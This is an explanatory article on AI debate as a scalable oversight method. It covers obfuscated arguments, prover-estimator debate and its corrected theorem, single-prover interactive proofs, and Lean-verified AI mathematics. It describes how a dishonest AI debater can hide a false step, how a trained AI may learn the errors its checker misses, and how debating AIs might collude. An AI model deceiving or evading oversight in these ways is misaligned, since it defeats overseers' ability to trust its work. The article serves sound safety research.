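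To study this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know. It can answer some questions that people can't, and either oracle can reply "I don't know". This makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with confident answers to questions that neither debater can answer, with one wrong answer among them. Bob doesn't know which step to pick, so he would have to expand all of them, and the debate would again take a million steps.

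They considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims that the number has no factors in any range, Bob can prove it wrong because he knows the factors. They call this a trapdoor question. The test requires that Bob can produce a question together with its answer, and that Alice can't tell it apart from the questions in the real debate.

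Bob can't always construct a problem whose answer he already knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample using a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the output is fixed, finding an input that produces it is as hard for Bob as it is for Alice. If the output can vary, Bob can choose an input, compute its output and ask Alice to find the input. The researchers didn't know which problems in general allow trapdoors.

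A reader raised the simpler problem that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know" to Bob's test question, which would prove nothing about the original question. One author agreed that they would need a way to show the two questions are about equally difficult, and said they didn't know how to define this usefully.

Another reader hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in recognisable circumstances, because the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error across many statements. The author thought weaker versions of these arguments were probably common, for instance whenever someone asks for the best option and Alice stops looking too early. Bob can often win those debates if he has more time to search. Factoring is harder because there is almost no intermediate stage between knowing none of the factors and knowing all of them, so a little extra work doesn't help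 him. The author also said they had found a different protocol with better properties, which became prover-estimator debate.

### Suitable tasks and the case for a plain checker

Doubly-efficient debate suits long tasks, provided an AI can write down the entire argument and people can judge each step and mostly agree about it. The caffeine review meets these conditions, as do program traces and many mathematical proofs. A legal contract may too, if the AI can explain each passage separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and a debater who reads every line can catch such an error.

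Long conjunctive arguments therefore suit debate again, as long as the AI can write them out in full. Bob can find a single error in one pass through the record, and the argument needs to tolerate errors only if people's answers are random.

But if an AI can read every step, it is less clear why we need a debate. The checker that Barnes and Christiano suggested in 2020, a model trained to imitate a person, could look for flaws in the written-out argument instead, which is much the same job that Bob does. After training, the two arrangements are almost identical, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep Bob running without human feedback and trust Alice's output as long as he reports no flaw.

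Debate differs from using a plain checker mainly in how the checking model learns. A plain checker learns from a sample of human verdicts. If it is wrong about one step in 10,000, it will raise around 100 false alarms in a correct argument with a million steps. Its misses may be more serious, because an Alice trained against it will learn to make the mistakes it overlooks. In debate, Bob trains against Alice as she improves, and a person settles each dispute, so he is penalized for false alarms and rewarded for finding types of error that nobody had shown him.

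Developers could give a plain checker some of the same advantages by having people review the steps it flags and retraining it on the results. The checker becomes more like a second debater as they do more of this. Whether the competition is worth the extra effort depends on how well a model can learn to imitate human verdicts on single steps, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test.

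## 2025 to 2026: prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, but this requirement is also its main drawback. In the pull request example, the coding AI would have to document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any objection before the reviewer raises it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to return to recursive debate, where the AIs expand only the part they disagree about, while still preventing a dishonest debater from hiding an error.

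Prover-estimator debate, a new protocol, was published in June 2025. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim in Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the false one as the older rules required. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can find the error in her argument, Bob wins.

In July 2026 they published a corrected version and noted in a footnote that the earlier preprint's main theorem was wrong because of how the preprint defined a stable argument. The correction kept the idea behind the protocol but changed which arguments an honest Alice can rely on.

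### One round

Suppose Alice claims that her changes to a program work, and Bob has estimated a 30% chance that they do. A round goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too low, too high or about right. Here she says it is too low.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. She might offer 20 tests, where each subclaim is that one test gives good evidence about part of the program. Everyone has agreed in advance how to combine the subclaims, for example that the changes work if at least 15 of the 20 are true.
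3. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He can also say that some of them tend to be true or false together.
4. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each subclaim, and then applies the combining rule. The result is 1 if the main claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus Bob's earlier figure. If she said "too high", it is Bob's figure minus the result. If she said "about right", it is zero. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
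6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim.

Alice's reward depends on whether Bob's figures are consistent. If his probabilities for the 20 tests imply that the changes have a 90% chance of working, he has contradicted his earlier estimate of 30%, and Alice gains 0.6 on average. If they still imply 30%, she gains nothing in this round. But if the changes work and Alice's evidence is good, Bob can only keep the figure at 30% by being badly wrong about some of the tests. Alice picks the test he is most wrong about and continues the debate from there.

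At the bottom of the tree, a human judgment replaces the random draw. If Bob gave a statement a 30% probability and a person confirms it, Alice gains 0.7. She has to state the facts at the bottom without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust them to suit the dispute. Cross-examination used copies of a debater for much the same purpose.

Alice can also earn a small opening reward. Before the first round, she answers the question, Bob gives his probability, and the protocol draws an answer using that probability. Alice earns the reward if the draw matches her answer. When both AIs are honest, this is the only reward she gets, because she has nothing to correct in Bob's later probabilities.

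### Why the rewards grow

A dishonest Bob can lie consistently for several rounds, and Alice may lose on the random draws during those rounds. The protocol therefore increases the payoffs each round, so that Alice gains more from catching Bob once than she may have lost in all earlier rounds.

The 2025 version gives a formula for how fast the stakes grow. If the protocol ignores errors of up to 10 percentage points and errors halve at each step up the tree, the stakes grow 80-fold per round. With stakes of 1, 80 and 6,400 in the first three rounds, Alice can lose at most 81 in the first two. If she catches Bob in the third, she gains on average at least 5% of 6,400, or 320.

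This makes the early rounds matter very little compared with the late ones. In a debate with five such rounds, the first round's stakes are about one 41-millionth of the last round's, and the opening reward is 80 times smaller still. An AI learning from these rewards would have to detect a very small advantage to honesty.

### One false subclaim that nobody can find

In a simple obfuscated argument, Alice splits a false claim into *q* subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither AI can do better than guess which. The protocol deals with this by having Bob give each subclaim a probability of 1/*q* of being false.

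Bob says that each of 100 subclaims is 99% likely to be true. Alice has to pick one and bet on whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99% of cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the 1% where it is false. Her average gain is zero whichever way she bets.

She will usually pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, he will be off by at most 1/*q*², or 0.01 percentage points. Bob's answers are also consistent. He said that the main claim was false, which follows from his account of the subclaims, that exactly one is false.

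Under the older rules, Bob knew just as much but had to guess which subclaim to dispute, with a one in a hundred chance of being right each round. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare his new position to that of a programmer reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob act on this kind of suspicion by giving Alice's claims low probabilities.

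This works even if Bob doesn't know the truth, as long as Alice can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average. If Alice had a method of picking subclaims that were false 20% of the time, Bob could use the same method and lower his probabilities for those subclaims. This assumes that Bob can do whatever Alice can, which is reasonable if both are copies of the same model.

### Why an honest argument has to be stable

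A dishonest Bob can use the same figures against an honest argument. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 correct steps. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is off by one percentage point on each step but by 100 points on the conclusion, because his account implies that the conclusion is certainly false.

Alice can correctly object that Bob's figure for any step is too low, but she gains only 0.01 times the stakes. Bob can therefore lie about the whole conclusion and move to nearly honest figures one level down with little penalty. An honest Bob would give exactly the same figures if one step were false. The protocol cannot distinguish a sound 100-step argument from an obfuscated one, and Bob wins in both cases.

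To avoid this, Alice needs a stable argument. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times as much. The 100-step argument has a factor of 100. The argument from 20 tests is much more stable if all the tests are good evidence, because Bob can make the claim fail only by supposing that at least six tests fail. If he is off by at most one percentage point on each test, he can give this at most a 20/6%, or about 3.3%, chance. The factor ρ has turned out to equal fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used.

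Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for uncertain judgments. Researchers who combine medical studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and readers are right to distrust a conclusion that depends on one study. The requirement is harder to accept for code, where a single bug can break a program however many other parts work. In that case, Alice has to find a different kind of argument, such as overlapping tests.

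If Alice is right but has no stable argument, Bob can beat her and the developers lose a correct answer. An honest Bob can still win on average when Alice is wrong, whether or not her argument is stable, so instability doesn't make the protocol accept falsehoods. For training, rejecting correct answers is less harmful than accepting false ones, but the protocol may still reject too many correct answers for a developer who needs to resolve hard questions.

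### What was wrong in the first version

The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the 2026 version uses marginal ones. A conditional probability is the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims, while a marginal probability is the chance that it is true without taking those answers into account.

The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three tests are good evidence, and in fact all three are. Bob assigns a 1.5% chance that exactly two are not good evidence, with each pair equally likely. Each test belongs to two of the three pairs, so his marginal error on each test is one percentage point, while his error on the conclusion is 1.5 points.

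The 2025 definition covered only lies that were small whatever the earlier answers had been. Bob's lie didn't qualify, because in his story the second test has a 50% chance of failing once the first has failed, which is far from the truth. If each test has at most a 1% chance of failing even after the others have failed, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.03%.

An argument could therefore count as stable even though Bob could change its conclusion much more than the definition suggested. He would also be hard to catch in this example, because the random draw has no failures in 98.5% of debates and none of the figures he gives along the way is off by more than one percentage point.

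The table shows the furthest Bob can move the conclusion under each definition if all the subclaims are true and his error on each is at most one percentage point.

| Argument | Conditional errors (2025) | Marginal errors (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three tests must be good | 0.03 points | 1.5 points |
| All of 100 steps must be correct | 63 points | 100 points |

The 2025 theorem required ρ to be below 1, and its main results used one half, so that errors would shrink at every step from the subclaims to the main claim. With marginal probabilities, this is impossible for any argument that could fail, because Bob can always say there is a 1% chance that enough subclaims fail together to overturn the main claim. He is then wrong by at most one percentage point on each subclaim and by one percentage point on the main claim. Errors usually grow, and four levels of the 15-out-of-20 rule can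 multiply an error by about 120.

The correction makes stability a matter of degree. The old definition made Alice's argument unusable unless it kept errors shrinking. She now needs ρ to stay small enough, across all the debate's levels, for the protocol to be worth the resources it uses.

### A-provability

An honest Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write 𝒜 for the set of strategies available to her, which in practice could be all the behaviours a model of a certain size can learn. They call a decomposition 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in this set gives the right answer to the original question, to every subclaim in the tree and to the facts at the bottom. The condition may fail for a small share of questions.

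A capable AI can check the lemmas in a proof that a primality test works, so that argument is 𝒜-provable. The claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor above some number *X* may well be true, but no AI that we know how to build could tell. The condition therefore excludes arguments that depend on such claims, so an honest Alice can't use them. Christiano's Klingon translator might fail the condition in another way, because it may have no subclaims that lead down to anything a person can check.

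Only an honest Alice needs 𝒜-provability. A dishonest Alice may split her claim into subclaims that nobody can answer, and the protocol must still work when she does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1, the main theorem, has two parts.

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice has an 𝒜-provable and sufficiently stable argument for almost every question. Then some honest strategy earns her at least a fixed positive reward on almost every question, against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
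- **Soundness.** For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward close to this minimum multiplied by the share of questions that she answers correctly. He needs a limited amount of computing power beyond hers.

If the minimum reward is one unit, an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can expect at most about 0.7 units against this Bob. She would earn more, about one unit, by being honest and making stable arguments.

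Alice has to choose her strategy first, and Bob then chooses the best reply to it, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The order matters because the proof builds Bob's strategy from Alice's. Li and colleagues note that this is a weaker guarantee than one in which honesty is best whatever the opponent does, and they expect it to make training less stable.

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average. Bob may lose to a false claim on a particular question, as long as lying doesn't benefit Alice across the whole pool of questions. This is enough to create the right training incentive, but a judge can't trust the outcome of every debate.

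Developers could use Alice's average payoff to check on training. If she had no stable arguments to give, or answered too many questions wrongly, her payoff would fall below a threshold known in advance. In the 2025 version, a payoff that met the threshold meant that she was right on more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions, where ε is the size of error that the protocol ignores. If ε were 1%, for example, that would be more than 96% of the questions.

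### The cost of a Bob who can't be fooled

The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with *q*, the number of subclaims per split, because he has to track how the subclaims are connected, and *q* subclaims have 2<sup>*q*</sup> possible combinations of true and false. In the 2025 version, the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2<sup>2*q*</sup>.

| Subclaims per split | 2<sup>2*q*</sup> |
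|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 trillion |
| 100 | about 10<sup>60</sup> |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the question, though it can be huge. For questions of length *n* whose full arguments take about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps, the 2025 theorem sets *q* at roughly *c*(8/ε)<sup>*c*</sup>. If *c* is 2 and ε is 10%, this gives 12,800 subclaims per split, even without the formula's unstated constant. The factor 2<sup>2*q*</sup> would then have more than 7,700 digits.

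The theorem's advantage over writing out the whole argument also appears only for very long arguments. In the 2025 version, the honest Alice's minimum reward is about 1/*n*, so Bob must keep her gains from other sources below this, which takes work that grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Checking the full argument takes about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> work, so Bob saves work only if *c* is greater than 3. With a reward gap of 1/*n*, the AIs may also need around *n* debates to get a useful training signal.

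These figures come from a worst-case proof, and a trained Bob might do well enough with far less. He wouldn't need to represent every combination if most subclaims were connected in simple ways. But the theorem doesn't show that such a Bob exists for any particular task.

### A strategy built by a procedure nobody can run

The proof shows that a good Bob exists by describing how to construct him.

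1. Start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely.
2. Look for a test, which Alice could carry out, that can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers on average.
3. If there is one, adjust his probabilities slightly in the direction that the test indicates.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess in small steps. The number of adjustments it can need has a known upper limit, which depends on the number of combinations and on how closely Bob has to match the truth. The final Bob only has to carry out these adjustments, so his strategy is reasonably small.

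Nobody can run the procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, and finding those would take an exponential amount of computation. Building Bob this way would require locating the error in every obfuscated argument, even though the finished Bob wouldn't need that information.

The proof is still useful because it rules out one reason for pessimism. Under the older rules, an honest debater might have needed to solve an impossible problem, and no amount of training would have helped. Under the new rules, a debater somewhat more powerful than Alice can carry out a strategy that works, but developers have to hope that ordinary training finds it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou train language models on the protocol and describe this as its first end-to-end test.

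### Stability from independent evidence

The 2025 version also tried to show that many questions have stable arguments. It backed up each human judgment with several pieces of independent evidence and took a majority vote. This approach adapts John von Neumann's 1956 method for building a reliable machine from unreliable parts.

The votes have to be repeated at every level of the tree, so the evidence needed multiplies. With five pieces per vote and four levels of voting, each original judgment needs 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, pieces of evidence. Each piece also has to be reliable even given all the others.

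Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol can't check this independence. Somebody has to establish it another way, for instance by knowing where the evidence came from. Ten studies of caffeine and learning might look independent because ten laboratories ran them, but if they all used the same badly designed exam, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Someone who checked the studies one at a time might not notice.

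Independence also matters for safety because the method replaces the original question with one about what a vote on the evidence would show. If the pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw, the two questions can have different answers. In that case, the debate will support the correct answer about the vote, which is the wrong answer to the original question.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a short forum note, calculates how much damage correlated errors can do. According to the note, nobody who works on debate had checked it, but the basic calculation is simple. If each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time and all the pieces are always wrong together, the vote is also wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, unlimited evidence reduces the variance of the average only as much as 100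 independent pieces would.

Under the corrected definition of stability, Bob can claim that errors occur together, so voting on each step no longer helps. Suppose Alice supports each of 100 necessary steps with five pieces of evidence. Bob can say that at one random step, three of the five are wrong. He is then off by only 0.6 percentage points on each piece but still by 100 points on the conclusion, so the factor ρ rises from 100 to about 167. Extra evidence still helps if the conclusion holds without some of it, as with the 20 tests.

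### Leaving mathematics to formal proof

Mathematical arguments are usually long chains in which every step must be correct, so they are about as unstable as an argument can be. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formally proving mathematical subclaims in Lean. Alice would write the proof in a form the program can check, and the AIs would debate only the rest of the argument.

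This division of work is sensible because Lean checks every step, so Bob can't gain by saying that one of them is probably wrong. But Alice has to write out the mathematical part in full, as in doubly-efficient debate, and she may know that a theorem is true long before she has a formal proof. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, since a program can be proved to meet a specification that isn't what the client wanted.

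The paper's history shows why a machine check is useful. In the acknowledgements of the earlier version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues jokingly thank Lean for rejecting Irving's attempts at the proof before he fully understood it. The main theorem still contained an error when the preprint came out, because a reasonable-looking definition didn't work in the proof.

### Whether this solves obfuscation

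Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post that the formal work impressed her but shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title, which describes the method as avoiding obfuscation, a little misleading.

Pfau asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation only threatened completeness, or might consider the proof that a suitable Bob exists too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that her main objection was that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original 2020 post. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness.

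The factoring example supports her objection. An honest Alice says that RSA-2048 is composite and defends the proof behind the primality test. Every step of the proof must be correct, so Bob can say that one of them is probably false without knowing which, and she loses. The protocol defeats the dishonest argument that the number has no factors in the same way, but it doesn't give the honest argument a way to win. The honest physics arguments from 2020, which had 20 or 30 connected statements, would probably fail too.

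Besides ignoring suspicious arguments, prover-estimator debate lets an honest debater win with an argument too large to write out, provided the conclusion can tolerate some errors. Barnes and Christiano had suggested in 2020 that such arguments were safe to trust because a random search would find a flaw. The new protocol adds precise conditions and a set of rewards to this suggestion. This is progress on tasks where the argument can tolerate errors, but the protocol does little for long arguments that a single error would overturn.

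Barnes described two kinds of hope for that class. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. Her method for constructing them might not work for every claim, and she thought it quite plausible that fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised would rule it out. Or honest debaters might usually find a compact and stable argument, though she doubted this more.

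Her second hope is for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would be able to find an error if there were one. In the factoring example, both debaters can quickly see whether a lemma about the primality test is correct, so such a protocol could accept that proof and still reject the search for factors. The trapdoor questions in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* were an attempt to do this, but they worked only for some problems. Prover-estimator debate isn't designed to do this, because Bob's probabilities show only that neither AI can find an error, which is also true when no error exists.

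Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. He said he and his colleagues wanted to run more experiments with human participants and to build datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so few researchers had studied it in detail. If he is right, a good result for debate in one of those experiments is poor evidence that obfuscation is rare.

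Barnes wanted experiments that test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer almost every time. Testing only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau.

Pfau thought it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist, and he described a dataset that could help. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they debate whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking each line won't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or more likely to appear in a textbook. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this task, which makes it a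 harder test of the theory than tasks that involve counting studies or running tests.

Another of Barnes's objections applies mainly to the 2025 version. She read its definition as requiring the error in a main claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That would rule out any argument in which errors can add up, including any conjunctive one. This was a fair reading of a definition with ρ below 1. The corrected definition has no such cut-off, and a conjunction of two steps has a factor of 2. But if an argument keeps splitting into two necessary halves, the factors multiply to about a million after 20 rounds of splitting. The argument then has about a million steps at the bottom too, so debate would save no work over checking them all.

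In the same comment, Barnes said that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. Her description fits the corrected version better than the one she was commenting on. A short argument can be fairly fragile, but a very deep one has to tolerate errors at every level.

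## July 2026: interactive proofs and other checks with a single AI

Prover-estimator debate works best on arguments that can absorb some errors. For these arguments, a judge may not need a second debater. If a false conclusion requires many false subclaims, a judge who checks a random sample of the argument's subclaims will usually find a false one. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi of MIT, develops this idea into theorems about when a judge can verify one AI's work without hearing from an opponent. It appeared in July 2026, the same month that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their protocol.

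### One prover and random questions

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a weak judge (theorists say "verifier") that a claim is true. The judge asks questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. If the claim is true, an honest prover always convinces the judge. If it is false, any prover has at most a small chance of convincing the judge, because the judge asks random questions that the prover can't predict.

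Suppose a wine expert claims that two bottles contain different wines, and the judge can't taste the difference. The judge tosses a coin to choose a bottle, secretly pours a glass from it, and asks the expert which bottle it came from. If the wines are identical, the expert can only guess, and will get 20 glasses in a row right about once in a million attempts. The judge can test the claim this way without an opposing expert, and gets evidence that a written statement could not have provided.

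The classical methods for checking a single prover work for every problem in PSPACE but, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues had noted, fail when human judgment is a black box. They rewrite each step of a computation as an algebraic formula, so that a mistake in one step changes the formula's value almost everywhere and a few random tests will find it. But nobody can write a formula for "a person would find a clear flaw in this study". A result relativizes if it still holds when the computation can consult a black box, and the 2018 debate theorem does relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any interactive proof meant to be relevant to AI safety.

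Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can do this for every computation. Suppose a claim holds only if people would approve all 10,000 steps of an argument. An AI can report 9,999 of their answers correctly and lie about one. Unless people's answers follow some pattern, the judge can't infer the false one from the others, so the judge has to ask people about practically every step. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would need to ask only one question, because an opponent who has read the whole record can point to the lie. The case for keeping the second debater is therefore clearest for long arguments that an AI can write out in full and that hold only if people would approve every step.

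### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation or the oracle. Their first condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, whichever answers those are.

For example, suppose an AI claims that most of 10,000 papers support a modelling assumption. Suppose also that developers already know the share in favour is either above 55% or below 45%. Changing 5% of the answers can't change the majority, so ε is 5%. The cryptographic version of the protocol then works as follows.

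1. The AI carries out the instructions and records each question for people, along with the answer it predicts they would give.
2. It sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the record. Finding a second record with the same fingerprint would take far too much computation, so the AI can no longer change its answers.
3. It uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that it has a record with this fingerprint, and that the instructions lead from those answers to the claimed result.
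4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 40 here. The AI reveals them, and people answer those 40 questions.
5. The judge accepts if all the answers match.

If at most 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, the result is still correct. If more than 5% are wrong, 40 checks will all miss the errors less than 13% of the time, and 100 checks less than 0.6%. The same number of checks would be enough for a million papers. The protocol needs steps 2 and 3 because sampling alone wouldn't stop the AI from miscounting the votes or changing its answers once it knew which ones the judge would check.

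Robustness is a demanding condition that has to hold for every question the instructions might be applied to, so a simple majority vote doesn't qualify unless something rules out close results. It also has to cover errors that change later questions. For example, a literature review might first ask whether animal studies count and then ask about each remaining study. A wrong answer to the first question could change all the later ones, and the definition still counts it as a single error.

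Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement when fallible people supply the answers, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue for stability. This is a good reason to want robust procedures, but it doesn't show that existing ones are robust, because the AI can choose which answers to misreport. Suppose the AI screens 10,000 abstracts for the caffeine review, and wrongly excluding ten studies would reverse the conclusion. The review can tolerate only nine wrong answers, so the judge would have to ask roughly 2,200 questions.

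*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with people's random mistakes but does little against an AI that lies strategically about a conjunctive argument. If five people judge each of 10,000 steps, three false answers about one step are enough to change the result. The computation therefore tolerates only two wrong answers out of 50,000, and the formula requires 50,000 checks, as many as there are answers. The paper leaves open how to turn the redundancy idea into a theorem.

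The protocol also requires an honest AI to carry out the whole computation, and the judge to have a description of it from the start. Li and colleagues point out that debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. Recursive debate therefore still has an advantage on error-tolerant arguments that are too long to write out, or that nobody can specify in advance. In the pull request example, developers have no list of 10,000 judgments that together would show the code works. Chen, Kalai and Xi say that how to verify tasks people don't know how to do is an open problem. They ran no experiments, and say it would be interesting to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

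### Answers that follow a polynomial

The second condition restricts the oracle but allows the computation to be arbitrarily fragile. The oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree, which is a formula whose highest power is small, such as *z*² + 3*z*. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree *k* agree at no more than *k* points, so a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere.

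For example, suppose the correct answer to question *z* is *z*², and the AI's record contains 1,000 questions. The AI encodes the questions as a polynomial *G*, where *G*(1) is the first question, *G*(2) the second and so on, and encodes its answers as a polynomial *F*. It commits to both before the judge asks anything. If all the answers are right, *F* equals *G*², which has a degree of at most 2,000. If any answer is false, *F* and *G*² are different polynomials, so they agree at no more than 2,000 points. The judge picks one point at random and asks the oracle whether *F* has the right value there. If the number system has a billion values, the chance of missing a false answer is at most two in a million.

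One query is enough to expose one lie, so this method would work even for a conjunctive argument. But the theorem assumes that the oracle can answer at the random point, which almost never corresponds to one of the original 1,000 questions. A person who can say whether a study is flawed can't answer at a point that doesn't correspond to any study. A database such as the web is a more plausible oracle, because a standard method extends its entries to a polynomial. Somebody the judge trusts would still have to compute the polynomial's value at the random point, and that value generally depends on the whole database. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

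The table compares the resources required under their four main theorems for a fixed chance of error. It omits constants, most logarithmic factors, and factors for question length and cryptographic strength. Here *n* is the input length, *ℓ* is the number of answers in the record, *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and *k* is the number of stages when later questions depend on earlier answers.

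| Version | Oracle queries by the judge | Judge's time | Rounds | Works against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance (Theorem 4.1) | 1/ε | ε*ℓD* + 1/ε + *n* | *D* | Any AI |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers (Theorem 4.5) | *k*/ε | *k*(ε*ℓD* + 1/ε + *n*) | *kD* | Any AI |
| Robust, with cryptography (Theorem 4.10) | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Constant | An AI that can't break the cryptography |
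| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography (Theorem 5.4) | 1 | *n* | log *n* | An AI that can't break the cryptography |

Without cryptography, the judge can do less computation by asking people more questions. A computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the check can be designed for the lower rate. If the record contains a million answers, this makes the largest term in the judge's time 50 times smaller but requires 50 times as many questions.

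### Whether debate needs an honest debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi want to do without an opposing AI because they think debate depends on unrealistic assumptions. They say it requires both AIs to have the right incentives to debate and to be equally capable, and one of them to be truthful.

This overstates what the theory assumes. As Chen, Kalai and Xi acknowledge, Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will be the winning strategy rather than assuming that one debater is truthful. Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The theorems don't all require the debaters to be equally able, either. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

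The complaint is stronger when applied to training. The soundness of debate means that some opponent could beat a lying debater, but training might not produce that opponent. If Bob is weak, or the two AIs learn to cooperate, the judge may never hear the objection that matters. An interactive proof is sound however the AI behaves, because the judge's own random questions expose the lie. On a task that meets one of the two conditions, a developer has good reason to prefer this guarantee.

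### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are rarely robust, but one AI is enough if it writes the proof in Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate.

AI companies now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released solutions to ten other problems, this time with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step.

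A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal for research mathematics. Still, one wrong sign is the kind of flaw that a random check of a long argument will miss and that Lean will reject. Errors can also spread between papers. A 62-page proof about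 which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the release that Leech and colleagues list as unconfirmed.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. How hard this is to check depends on the statement. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library, so an expert can check it without a debate. If a statement relied on dozens of new definitions, a mismatch could be easy to miss, and a debate opponent who looked for one would be more useful.

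Formal proof is therefore better than debate for conjunctive mathematics, provided someone can produce the formal version. For the 58% of results without a complete Lean proof, people still need another way to find mistakes.

### A single critic

One option is to have a second AI read the proof and point out errors, without letting the first AI reply. Li and colleagues note that Shao and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind on a large scale to train DeepSeekMath-V2 for mathematical reasoning. One model criticised a proof, and another criticised the criticism. The second step matters because a critic that is rewarded for finding errors may learn to invent them.

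A critic is enough, and a debate would add little, when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, the judge can look at the line where the critic says a sign is wrong, or run a program on an input that the critic says will crash it.

Debate is more useful when an objection needs checking. In the pull request example, if the judge had seen only the reviewer's first objection, they would have had to trace a function or take the reviewer's word for it. The coding AI's replies narrowed the dispute to something the judge could look up. Critiquing the critique is a step toward debate, and Li and colleagues call the method that Shao and colleagues used "debate-like".

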